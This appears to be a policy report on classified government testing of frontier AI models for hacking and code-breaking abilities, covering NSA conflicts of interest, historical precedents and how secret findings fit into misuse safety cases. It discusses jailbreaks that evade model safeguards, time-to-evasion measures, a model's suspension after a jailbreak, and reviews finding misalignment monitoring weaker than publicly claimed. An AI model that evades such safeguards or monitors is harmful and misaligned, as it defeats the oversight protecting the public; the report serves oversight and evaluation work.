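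The test questions should mostly stay secret. Agencies could release old questions after replacing them, if they contain no sensitive facts, so that outsiders could judge how good the tests were. Meanwhile, public benchmarks such as ExploitBench can give outsiders a rough comparison. Jake Taylor, whom Protect Democracy describes as CAISI's founding director, goes further, arguing that the value of trusted, independent testing standards outweighs any risk from disclosing them.

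The government could immediately publish the number of trusted partners and the criteria for choosing them. It could add the names after a model's general release, when stealing a partner's access would matter less, and leave out any organisation that showed it would still be in danger. Some developers would object to naming their customers, so the government would have to tell them about this condition before they handed over their lists. Until the names were published, members of Congress with clearances could inspect the full list and the names of any organisations officials had rejected.

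## Agencies that review capabilities they also use

The NSA defends networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so its staff may want to use a model that is good at hacking as well as assess its dangers. This makes the agency's secrecy harder to accept than it would be if the NSA only defended networks.

That interest could distort a review. NSA staff might play down a model's dangers because they want to keep using it, and by June the agency was reportedly already using Mythos for some of its own work. Staff might instead exaggerate the dangers to keep a useful ability away from everyone else. They could also set the threshold for review low in order to see more models early. Thirty days of sole access to a model that finds software flaws would let the agency use those flaws abroad before anyone fixes them. Nobody has shown publicly that the agency has done any of this, but it would be hard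 to show because the test and the threshold are secret.

The US government has faced the same conflict for decades over software flaws and codes.

### How agencies decide whether to disclose a software flaw

When an American agency discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, who can fix it for everyone, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to break into other people's systems. Since 2010, agencies have been supposed to make this choice through the vulnerabilities equities process (VEP), in which "equities" means the competing interests at stake.

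Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how the government decides whether to disclose software flaws its agencies find. The review board includes the CIA, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the Departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. The agency that finds a flaw submits a description and recommends disclosure or secrecy. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they cannot agree, the board votes. The agency has seven business days to disclose the flaw if the board votes for disclosure. The board reviews any flaw it votes to keep secret every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or a foreign government are exploiting it.

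Agencies can withhold flaws from the board if they bought them under a non-disclosure agreement or if a foreign government shared them on similar terms, but they must tell the other members how many they withheld.

For the first few years, most agencies ignored the process. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, says that only the NSA was reviewing the flaws it held, and did so internally, so an agency that could use the flaws was deciding alone whether to keep them secret. In 2017, the government published a revised charter that put the National Security Council in charge and stated that disclosure is in the national interest in the "vast majority of cases".

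In the White House's *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent is the Right Thing*, Rob Joyce, then its cybersecurity coordinator, defended keeping some software flaws secret. He called disclosing every flaw "tantamount to unilateral disarmament", because criminals and hostile states would keep looking for flaws of their own. He also thought American disclosures were unlikely to fix the particular flaws those adversaries used. Joyce promised an annual public report with figures.

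Congress later required the government to report some figures. Under the statute, as reproduced on congress.wiki, the Director of National Intelligence must tell the intelligence committees each year how many flaws agencies submitted, disclosed and left out. The director must also publish an unclassified appendix stating how many flaws were disclosed and how many software makers are known to have fixed. When Zero Day reported on the appendices, only the one for 2023 was public, although the requirement dates back to 2018.

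The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is three short paragraphs long. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws, including 29 that were new to the process and ten from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The number fixed is unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

Officials used to say that the government disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws it reviewed. The appendix doesn't give the number reviewed, so readers can't use it to check that claim. If the claim held for new flaws in 2023, 29 disclosures would imply about 32 reviews, with three flaws kept secret. The ten older flaws that the board released that year would then be about three years' worth of withheld flaws. That is possible, but the published figures are equally consistent with a much larger stockpile. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden,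 who published the appendix, complained that the public cannot see how often agencies that attack networks outvote agencies that defend them. That number would be the best single measure of the conflict of interest.

AI models weaken the case for keeping flaws secret, because other people's models may find the same ones. Zero Day cites a 2017 study by RAND, a research organisation, of one set of flaws that a private seller had offered the government. They generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or a new version of the software happened to remove them. If flaws last *L* years on average and disappear at a steady rate, the share that disappears within a year is 1 − e^(−1/*L*). If *L* is seven, that is about 13 per cent, so a yearly review of each secret seems reasonable. But open-weight models are only months behind closed ones in cyber ability. If flaws came to last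 six months on average, 86 per cent would be found within a year, some of them by hostile hackers. The board would also have far more flaws to consider, since Mythos can find thousands.

If NSA staff found a flaw by running a developer's unreleased model during a review, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process would presumably apply, because a government agency had found the flaw. The developer would have no vote in that process and might never learn of the flaw.

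The models themselves have no equivalent of the VEP, which at least gives agencies with protective missions a vote. The NSA's director only has to consult other officials about the threshold for review, and can overrule them. The Federation of American Scientists objects mainly to one official both setting the standard and applying it. An honest mistake in the standard would affect every decision, and a director who wanted early access to a particular model could choose a standard that it met.

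### The voluntary review of cryptography papers

The closest precedent for the current review dates from the early 1980s, when the NSA asked academics to let it read their cryptography papers before publication. The agency had controlled most American knowledge of cryptography until the 1970s, when university researchers began to publish powerful new methods of encryption. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing from his home address, warned an engineering society that presenting such papers at its symposium might break arms export law, but the society went ahead. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that the agency's director denied any attempt to suppress the work. In 1978 the government ordered George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who had applied for a patent on an encryption device, to keep it secret or face prison. It gave him no reason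 and no route of appeal, and dropped the order after a public outcry.

The NSA wanted legal controls. *Keeping Secrets*, Corrigan-Gibbs's 2014 article in Stanford Magazine, reports that the agency's director, Bobby Inman, first sought a law like the Atomic Energy Act but found no support for it. In 1980, the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group at the NSA's request. Diffie and Landau (2002) write that the NSA hoped the group would recommend legal restraints.

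The group had nine members, including mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. They considered a compulsory review and rejected it, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed. They had not asked for security clearances. They proposed a voluntary trial instead, in which authors would send a paper to the NSA and a journal at the same time. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. The author could still publish regardless of the committee's view.

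Davida cast the only vote against the plan. He argued that it was hard to separate basic research from knowledge of actual code systems, and feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and objected to two. Wallerstein reports that everyone involved was satisfied with how those two cases ended. But the agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through. The worry was reasonable, because a researcher with such a result would have the strongest motive to publish it quickly.

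Accounts conflict on whether the scheme ended. Inman recalled that it ran for about ten years and then "fell apart" as uses for cryptography multiplied. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) states that the procedure was still in effect and that the NSA had asked for only a few changes. Perhaps the procedure formally remained in effect after most authors had stopped using it. The scheme suited a small field, in which Wallerstein counted a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year.

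The NSA's interest in breaking codes had a larger effect on technical standards than on papers. In the 1970s the government was preparing the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and many other businesses later used. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, the NSA tried to persuade IBM, the designer, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker has to try. The compromise therefore made the key 256 times easier to guess, and the NSA's preferred length would have made it 65,536 times easier. The National Research Council gives IBM's original key as 128 bits, which would make the reduction far larger. In 1979 Inman called the accusation that the NSA had tampered with the standard "totally false", but documents declassified decades later showed that this was misleading at best.

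Although the NSA weakened the standard in one respect, other changes it suggested seem to have strengthened it against a method of attack that few outsiders knew about. Outside experts could see that the key was short and campaigned against it, but they could not work out what the other changes were for.

### The cryptography pause of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about their progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work.

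On 2 December the NSA and several technology companies announced that at least one important encryption protocol was weaker than experts had believed. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The two companies were also restricting their customers' ability to find weaknesses in widely used codes. The White House promoted the statement on social media.

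VandeHei was unsure whether every company had paused. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed sources who said all three had. By their account, Anthropic stopped in October and Google in November. They also said the NSA was considering much stricter rules, under which people in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and the agency would get a first look at any significant code-breaking result. Reuters could not establish whether these rules would be legal requirements or who would enforce them.

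The NSA's two missions conflict most when it gets the first look. An agency that is first to learn of a weakness can warn the public, or it can read foreign messages for as long as the weakness lasts. The VEP might not cover this choice when a company reports its own discovery, because according to Zero Day, the VEP covers flaws that the government, its contractors or foreign partners discover.

The NSA's conduct in December counts in its favour. It issued its warning sooner than the companies expected and followed it with instructions, and all three companies welcomed this. An agency interested only in breaking codes would have said nothing. However, several companies already knew about the weaknesses, so the NSA could not have relied on them staying secret for long. Its behaviour would be harder to predict if it were the only outsider that knew.

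The proposed rules would be much stricter than the 1980s scheme, under which authors could ignore the NSA's advice and nobody needed a clearance to do the research. One of Reuters' sources said that some foreign cryptographers might see their own work classified and lose the right to read it. But supervising three companies would be far easier for the NSA than supervising every university that teaches cryptography, so the rules might not fail for the reason Inman gave.

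They could still fail because of research abroad. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the work that Americans could not, and that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, made a related argument that month in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*. She wants researchers to disclose weaknesses carefully but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

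The timing supports them. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese companies kept working on the problem, the pause would have used up about two-thirds of that lead. A short pause might still be worthwhile if the weaknesses were easy to exploit and defenders were using the time to replace old encryption. The NSA and the companies know how easy the weaknesses were to exploit, but the public does not.

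Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, sided with the government, calling code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and saying officials were right to decide who sees the work and when. His support shows that at least one developer accepts the NSA's authority here, but a company that wants good relations with a powerful customer has reasons to say so.

### The government as a customer

Three days after signing the order that set up the NSA's test, President Trump issued NSPM-11, the memorandum on adopting AI for national security. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs the national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". The models they adopt must be reliable, controllable and lawful to use. The memorandum also requires the NSA's director and other officials to help companies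 secure their technology, so the agency is supposed to judge the companies' models while using them and helping to protect them.

A customer has good reasons to test a product thoroughly, but it looks for different faults than a misuse reviewer does. If a model refuses to write a cyberattack on a power station, a misuse reviewer sees a working safeguard, while a military hacker with lawful orders to attack that station sees a defect. The hacker can reasonably ask for a special version without the refusal, and supplying one does not harm the public product. The problem arises if the agency comes to think of the capability mainly as something it needs.

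The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on surveillance and weapons shows how badly relations between an AI company and a government customer can deteriorate. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which led to litigation. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for* (2026) notes that the government usually reserves this label for foreign adversaries.

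The NSA decides whether Anthropic's models need review, and it is overseen by the Defense Department, which is in a legal fight with Anthropic. Nothing public suggests that the dispute affected any test. But if the NSA designated an Anthropic model as a covered frontier model and passed over a similar one from a friendlier company, Anthropic could not compare the scores. The NSA could not easily clear itself of suspicion either, because it would have to publish the evidence.

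### Whether only the NSA can do the work

The usual reply is that nobody else can do the reviews. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to attack the best models and handle an encryption crisis. Its headquarters site in Fort Meade, Maryland, has tens of thousands of workers and some of the most advanced code-breaking technology in the world, while CAISI is tiny by comparison.

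This is probably right for code-breaking. The NSA, for example, knew how to protect the Data Encryption Standard from an attack that few others had heard of. The claim is less convincing for testing AI models in general, since Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak that led to Fable's suspension.

An agency can also know how to attack a system without knowing how much harm the attack would do. Katie Moussouris, the former Microsoft employee and security executive who read Amazon's report on Fable, told Zero Day that no formula reliably measures the risk from a software flaw. She said even Microsoft struggles to find out which medical devices or bank machines contain its code. The NSA's hackers may be the best people to test whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, but the people who run hospitals know better what would happen next. The agency's skill is a strong reason to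 let it run the tests, but a weaker reason to let it decide alone what the results mean.

### Research centres as independent assessors

The Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research and development centres check the government's testing standards. Outside organisations run these centres under long-term government contracts. The proposal's candidates include a security centre at MITRE, a codes and computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared technical staff, and have worked with the agencies that Trump put in charge of the benchmark. The centres would assess the standards, but the agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud services for government use.

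A second team of cleared engineers could catch honest mistakes, such as a test that let a model retry too few times or a cutoff that made no sense, without publishing any of the questions. The centres also take no money from AI developers, so they have no financial stake in whether a model escapes review.

The centres take money from the Defense Department, which would also choose them under the proposal. The conflict of interest lies with the NSA and its parent department, and the centres are independent of neither. An engineer whose employer depends on defence contracts might point out a faulty test but hesitate to write that the NSA was setting a threshold to suit its own hackers. Another department could choose and pay the assessors, and Congress could require them to send any disagreement to its intelligence committees. Assessors would also need enough time. The Federation considers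 the cost manageable, but checking each decision within a 30-day review would take much longer than checking a standard once.

The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. This would limit an agency's freedom to favour its own contractors when it helps choose who gets early access to a model.

### CAISI as lead evaluator

The Atlantic Council, a think tank, proposes taking the leading role away from the intelligence agencies. Under its plan, CAISI would evaluate the models and CISA would supply information on threats. The Commerce Department's export control bureau could restrict a model only if CAISI found in writing that the restriction was necessary. Congress would write these roles into law, along with public criteria for restricting a model, a notice period and a right of appeal. An emergency order would require a written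 finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to Congress's commerce and intelligence committees within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence.

The plan would separate the people who judge a model's hacking ability from the people who want to use it. It might also have changed the Fable case. Anthropic reported that CAISI's researchers considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong, so officials might have struggled to get the written finding they needed.

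But CAISI would have a different conflict of interest, because it and the export control bureau both belong to the Commerce Department. A Commerce Secretary who wanted to punish or protect a company could pressure both. The Atlantic Council acknowledges that CAISI lacks money and a confirmed director, and that companies may stop sharing information with it if that information can lead to a ban. The council therefore wants review thresholds that don't depend on what companies volunteer.

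Congress tried a similar transfer in 1987, when it gave NIST responsibility for civilian computer security standards, partly because of a dispute over the NSA's plans to stop endorsing the Data Encryption Standard. NIST still relied on the NSA for technical help, and in 1989 the two agencies signed an agreement on working together. In 1993 the White House proposed a standard for encrypted telephone calls that would let law enforcement obtain a copy of the key. The NSA had supplied the algorithm, which was secret. NIST adopted the standard even though nearly all the written comments it received opposed it.

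CAISI could end up just as dependent, because it would need the NSA to tell it which networks to imitate and which foreign techniques matter. It would be better protected if it had enough engineers of its own to question that advice, and if the law required it to record in its finding any test it relied on but could not repeat.

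## Using a classified result in a safety case

A developer whose model passes a classified test will want to cite the result as evidence that the model is safe to release. The result's value to everyone else depends on which parts of the developer's argument rely on it, and how much of the argument would still hold if the result were wrong.

### A small misuse safety case

Suppose the developer of Kestrel, the invented model that went through the NSA's review earlier, wants to show that releasing it will lead to no more than one extra successful attack on critical infrastructure every two years. The developer could argue that Kestrel gives attackers little uplift. It could also argue that safeguards keep most attackers from using Kestrel's abilities, or that it will catch the remaining attackers in time. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls an argument from a model's limited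 capabilities an inability safety case, and one from measures against misuse a control safety case.

A developer would normally combine these arguments, since it could rarely prove any one of them well enough to rely on it alone. Let *a* be the number of serious attempts a year, *u* the uplift from Kestrel without safeguards, *s* the share of attackers who get past the safeguards, and *k* the share of those the developer fails to catch in time. The expected number of extra successful attacks a year is *a* × *u* × *s* × *k*. Suppose there are 200 attempts, the uplift is three percentage points, one attacker in ten gets past the safeguards, and the developer misses half of those. That gives 200 × 0.03 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.3 extra successful attacks a year. This is within the developer's limit of 0.5, as it would be for any uplift up to five percentage points.

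| Claim | Evidence outsiders could read | Where a classified finding enters |
|---|---|---|
| Kestrel adds at most five points to an attacker's chance of success | The developer's own hacking tests | The NSA's benchmark result |
| Kestrel could not cause harm on this scale in any other way | Published research on threats | Intelligence on what attackers are attempting |
| The safeguards stop nine attackers in ten | The red team's record | Cleared experts' opinion on whether the red team's requests were realistic |
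| The company catches half of the rest in time | Figures on account bans | How quickly Kestrel can break into a defended network |
| The company will maintain the safeguards | Its written policies | Nowhere |

The conclusion depends on all five claims, so careful documentation of the other four can't make up for an error in the NSA's uplift figure. If the true uplift is ten points, the expected number of attacks rises to one a year, twice the limit.

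The developer could instead leave the classified result out of the case and assume the worst about Kestrel. If it assumed an uplift of 20 points, it would have to show that only one attacker in 80 both gets past the safeguards and escapes notice, compared with one in 20 in the original case. Without the NSA's pass, the developer would therefore need protections four times as good. A reader who gives the pass no weight can still check whether the protections meet that stricter standard.

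Clymer and colleagues take roughly this approach. They assume that their model would give real help without safeguards, which rules out an inability argument, and they measure the safeguards by the time it takes to evade them. Suppose an amateur needs 100 useful answers and could ask an unprotected model ten questions a day, finishing in ten days. If evading the safeguards takes another 50 days, the amateur has the same chance of success on day 60 as on day ten with an unprotected model. In simplified notation, *p*₁(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*₀(*r*/*Q*), where *r* is the number of requests, *Q* is how many the person makes per day, *E*(*r*) is the time spent on evasion, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the chances of success without and with the safeguards. Many people would give up before day 60. The developer averages the chance of success over how long people are willing to keep trying, multiplies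 it by the number of attempts and the damage from a success, and subtracts the risk that existed without the model.

A red team can measure the evasion time without classified information. The other inputs come from capability tests and the judgement of threat experts, and the paper's evidence for several claims is "expert assessment". If those experts are cleared reviewers, the developer would have to support these claims with a secret opinion.

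The claim about catching attackers in time depends on how fast they can do damage. Clymer and colleagues allow their developer a month to respond to a new danger. That was fast enough in their simulation, where risk passed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. But their inputs are illustrative, and they leave much faster-developing threats, which may well include hacking, as an open problem. If Mythos needs only hours to get into classified systems, as Senator Warner was told, a response within a month would come too late. The developer can't settle this question for Kestrel on its own, because it has no defended government network on which to time the model.

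### How the join fails

A reader of Kestrel's safety case would want to know what the NSA tested. If the benchmark covered office networks but not the control systems of power stations, a pass would support only part of the claim about infrastructure. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates asked President Trump to publish the framework for the review. Publication would probably show how the review works but not which kinds of attack the benchmark includes.

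The scope of a classified test matters especially when there are many ways to cause harm. Clymer and colleagues suggest choosing tasks that are unusually easy or look nearly harmless. If the red team can't get the model to help with those, it probably can't get help with anything worse. The NSA could say whether it chose its tasks this way without naming any of them. Without that information, a developer that cites the pass has to guess what the result covers.

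The NSA might also have tested something different from the product. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models, but a developer may adjust a classifier just before launch and again when customers complain. Clymer and colleagues address this problem by listing the differences between the test and the product. In their example, the developer patches newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours in both, but in the test it also patches after every three red-team requests that get answered. Experts in the example judge that amateurs gain nothing from more than three answers a day, so the extra patching does not make the test too lenient. Readers can dispute this reasoning because it is written down, but outsiders cannot do the same for a secret test unless the agency or the developer publishes an equivalent list.

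A test of the right version may still measure the wrong thing. The June order's benchmark measures how well a model can hack. If Kestrel does well with its safeguards off, the safety case depends entirely on the safeguards, which the benchmark doesn't test. The developer could still truthfully announce that the NSA had reviewed Kestrel, and readers might take this as evidence that the safeguards work.

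People who test safeguards should also describe which kinds of jailbreak they looked for. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which only unlock requests that were probably harmless, from narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal ones. A team that spent a week searching for a universal jailbreak and found none might never have looked for a narrow one that helps with the attack in the safety case.

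Suppose the NSA tells Kestrel's developer that it has "no concern", and the safety case needs to show an uplift of at most five points. That finding is more than enough if the NSA's threshold for concern is two points, but not enough if it is ten. Neither the developer nor the safety case's readers know the threshold, so they can't tell whether the finding is enough.

An agency might also have meant that the model raises no concern compared with models already on sale. This is a sensible way to decide whether one more release matters, but the baseline rises with each release. If five successive models each add one point more than the last, and each is approved because it is only slightly better, the fifth adds five points more than the model that preceded the series. The August framework reportedly uses a similar relative standard to choose which models to review.

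Later changes can invalidate a pass that was right at the time. The developer might connect Kestrel to better tools, or loosen a classifier that annoys programmers, as Anthropic planned to do with Fable's once it could better tell misuse from ordinary work. The agency might learn of a new foreign technique that its test left out. In an open safety case, someone would notice that the evidence was out of date. A secret finding has no visible date or conditions, so the developer could go on citing it in good faith long after the agency had changed its mind.

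### What a secret pass is worth

A simple example shows how much the value of a classified result depends on the quality of a test that readers can't see. In this example, a model counts as dangerous if its uplift is above five points, and 200 out of 1,000 models are dangerous. A reader who knows nothing else would give each model a 20 per cent chance of being dangerous. The test wrongly flags 10 per cent of the 800 safe models and passes the other 720.

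If the test catches 90 per cent of the dangerous models, 20 of them pass, along with 720 safe ones. The chance that a model that passed is dangerous is then 20/740, or 2.7 per cent. If the test catches only 40 per cent, 120 dangerous models pass and the chance rises to 120/840, or 14.3 per cent. For a catch rate *c*, the chance is 0.2(1 − *c*) / [0.2(1 − *c*) + 0.72], where 0.2 is the share of all models that are dangerous and 0.72 is the share that are safe and pass.

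| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Chance that a model is dangerous after a pass |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.7% |
| 81% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 20.0% |

In the last row, the test flags dangerous and safe models equally often, so a pass doesn't change the estimated risk. The developer could cite the same pass whichever of the four rows applied. A reader who thought catch rates of 90 and 40 per cent equally likely would put the risk at 8.9 per cent, more than three times the risk that remains after a pass on a test known to catch 90 per cent of dangerous models.

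The starting figure of 20 per cent also affects the answer. If it were 5 per cent, a pass would lower it to 0.6 per cent after the better test and 3.4 per cent after the worse one. But readers can choose their own starting figure and argue about it in public, whereas only the agency can estimate the catch rate.

A second pass from another agency helps only if the two agencies make different mistakes. Suppose two tests each catch 40 per cent of dangerous models and their errors are unrelated. A model that passes both has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous. If the agencies use the same tasks and count successes the same way, the second pass could add nothing, and the chance would stay at 14.3 per cent, as it was after the first. NSA and CAISI staff may share tasks, since the order's drafters intended NIST to have a say in the benchmark, but outsiders can't see whether they do.

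The number of attempts also matters. Suppose a developer submits essentially the same model up to three times and announces the first pass. If the test catches 90 per cent of dangerous models each time and the attempts are independent, 27 per cent of dangerous models will pass at some point. The chance that a model announced as passing is dangerous is then 6.4 per cent. If the developer made real improvements between attempts, the later result deserves more trust, but readers can't tell from the announcement alone whether that happened.

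The same uncertainty affects a secret warning. A model flagged by the better test has a 69 per cent chance of being dangerous, while one flagged by the worse test has a 50 per cent chance. In the Fable dispute, officials and Anthropic disagreed about a finding whose reliability neither had quantified.

### How developers describe government tests

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written about government testing, or the lack of it, when explaining the safety of their models. Some of these descriptions are much more useful than others to someone checking a safety case.

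| Description | Government tester | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 report on its web-research model | None for nuclear weapons | A full evaluation would need the Energy Department |
| OpenAI's 2026 report on GPT-5.6 | AI Security Institute | Several weaknesses the institute found |
| Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 | NNSA | Testing took place, with no score, threshold or conclusion |
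| Anthropic's June 2026 announcement about Fable 5 | CAISI | The safeguards are "extraordinarily strong", with no account of the tests |

OpenAI's 2025 report may be the most helpful of the four on nuclear weapons, even without government evidence, because anyone reconstructing its argument can see where that evidence is missing. Anthropic probably had better evidence about Claude Opus 4, but readers can't use a finding in an argument without knowing whether it was favorable or unfavorable.

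The list of weaknesses in the GPT-5.6 report is also more informative than praise would be, because finding several problems is indirect evidence that the institute's testers have a decent catch rate. CAISI's opinion of Fable may rest on equally thorough testing. But Anthropic does not say how long CAISI's researchers spent, which attacks they tried or how many succeeded, so the same words could describe a month of skilled attacks or an afternoon of testing. None of the four descriptions includes the tester's own error rate.

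### METR and the withheld evidence

The work that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has done for Anthropic is an example of an outsider reading evidence that the public can't. It concerns misalignment, a related risk in which a model acts against its developer's intentions without a user asking it to. The evidence was commercially sensitive but did not involve state secrets.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has public and private versions. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the private version. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low. But examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They agreed about the risk mainly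 because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to the safeguards and training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The overall conclusion survived, but with different support. A reader of the public version might have thought that monitoring would keep the risk low even as models improved. After the review, the same reader would expect the reassurance to weaken over the next few models, because it depended on the models' limited abilities. The same could happen in a safety case about misuse. If Kestrel's developer relied on catching attackers in time and a secret exercise showed that the monitors missed most of them, the case might still hold this year because Kestrel was mediocre at hacking.

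Under the terms of the review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the text. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. But a veto makes it hard to interpret published reviews as a group, because the public sees only those the company allowed. If an agency had a veto over outside reviews of its findings, readers would have the same problem, and a blocked review would be less likely to leak.

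By November METR had much more access but could say less about what it saw. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

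One of these redactions shows how a public version can mislead without being false. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of the August report. Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

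The difference matters little until someone has to compare the number with a limit. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An agency that writes "below the threshold" about a model with an uplift of 4.9 points would omit the same kind of information.

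### A public summary with error rates

The simplest way to connect a secret finding to an open argument is for the agency to publish a short summary written to fit the claim it supports. For Kestrel, the NSA could state that it tested the 3 September version, without safeguards, on attacks against office networks and industrial controls, and that the uplift was below five points. It could also state how often its test misses dangerous models and flags safe ones, and when the finding expires. None of this would disclose a test task, a software flaw or a foreign hacker's method.

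The agency would first have to know its own error rates, and it may not. To estimate its catch rate, it would need dangerous models to test. Staff could make some by training existing models on secret hacking methods inside a secure system, then have colleagues run the test without knowing which models these were. If the test caught all of 15 such models, the agency could be 95 per cent confident that its true catch rate was at least 82 per cent. In the earlier calculation, that would lower the chance that a model is dangerous after passing to 4.8 per cent or less. A model that picked up its skills in ordinary training might be harder to catch than these artificial ones. Even a rough estimate would be much better than none, because without one a reader can't rule out any row of the table.

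The agency could deal with changes to the model by adding a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's files that changes whenever the files do. Anyone with access to the released files could then check whether the agency had tested the same ones. This works well for the model, which stays fixed between versions, but poorly for classifiers that the developer updates daily. The developer could promise to resubmit those classifiers after any change that makes them let through more of the requests in a fixed test.

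A summary would reassure readers only if they believed the agency, and the NSA has an interest in some of the answers. Summaries also work better for hacking than for nuclear weapons, where even a one-line finding can be sensitive. The NNSA's indicator list offers another way to use an agency's knowledge in a safety case, because it put that knowledge into a safeguard whose test score Anthropic could publish. But the score measures how well one filter worked, not what Claude knows about weapons.

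### A cleared auditor

An auditor with a clearance could read both the secret finding and the developer's argument and check whether the finding supports the argument. The auditor could see, for example, that the NSA had tested office networks while the developer was making claims about power stations, or that the threshold for "no concern" was ten points when the case needed five. Anyone allowed to read both documents could spot these mistakes without special hacking skill. At present there may be nobody in that position, since agency staff don't normally see a developer's account records and few of the developer's staff can see the agency's results.

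An auditor of a misuse case could follow two of METR's public reporting practices without revealing a secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on risks from AI agents inside four developers, states at the start that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. In a March review of an Anthropic report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed the public evidence it had used separately from the non-public evidence. The auditor would need a guaranteed right to say that a redaction had mattered, because otherwise an agency could remove the only sentence warning readers to be careful.

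Readers would still have to trust the auditor's report, but the auditor's only job would be to check the argument. An auditor who read the NSA's results without watching the test would also depend on the NSA for the facts. Some reformers want research centres to check the government's testing standards, and those centres have engineers with security clearances who could also do the auditor's work and repeat part of a test. The auditor would have to stay on after the release and hear about changes from both sides, or the check would go out of date along with the finding.

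### A safety case in two versions

Developers could also write the whole safety case twice, with a full version for cleared readers and a public version that keeps the same structure. Anthropic does something similar for commercial secrets. Its argument about misalignment consists of eight numbered claims, some with several subclaims, and the public report has a section on the scope of its redactions. This structure lets readers see which claim's evidence has been withheld. In Kestrel's case, the public version could include the claim about uplift with a note that its evidence is classified, and readers could work out that the whole argument depends on whether the figure is under five points.

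State secrets create a practical difficulty that Anthropic did not face. Anthropic held all its own evidence, so it could write both versions and give METR the full one. No single organisation holds all the evidence for a misuse case. The agency would have to write the secret part about Kestrel's abilities and the developer the part about accounts and safeguards, and they might not be allowed to read each other's parts. Only someone who could see both parts would then have the complete version.

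The factor-of-two episode suggests that the public version should never sound more reassuring than the full one. If the secret estimate is 4.9 points with a real chance of being above five, the public text should state that the estimate is close to the limit and might be over it. The developer has a reason to prefer more comfortable wording, so a cleared auditor should check the public wording too. The auditor's job is much easier when the developer numbers the claims and marks the secret parts. For hacking, a public summary from the agency should come first, because it needs no new institution and would let independent experts, who can judge a good deal of cyber evidence, do some of the checking.

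### The auditors promised under the September accord

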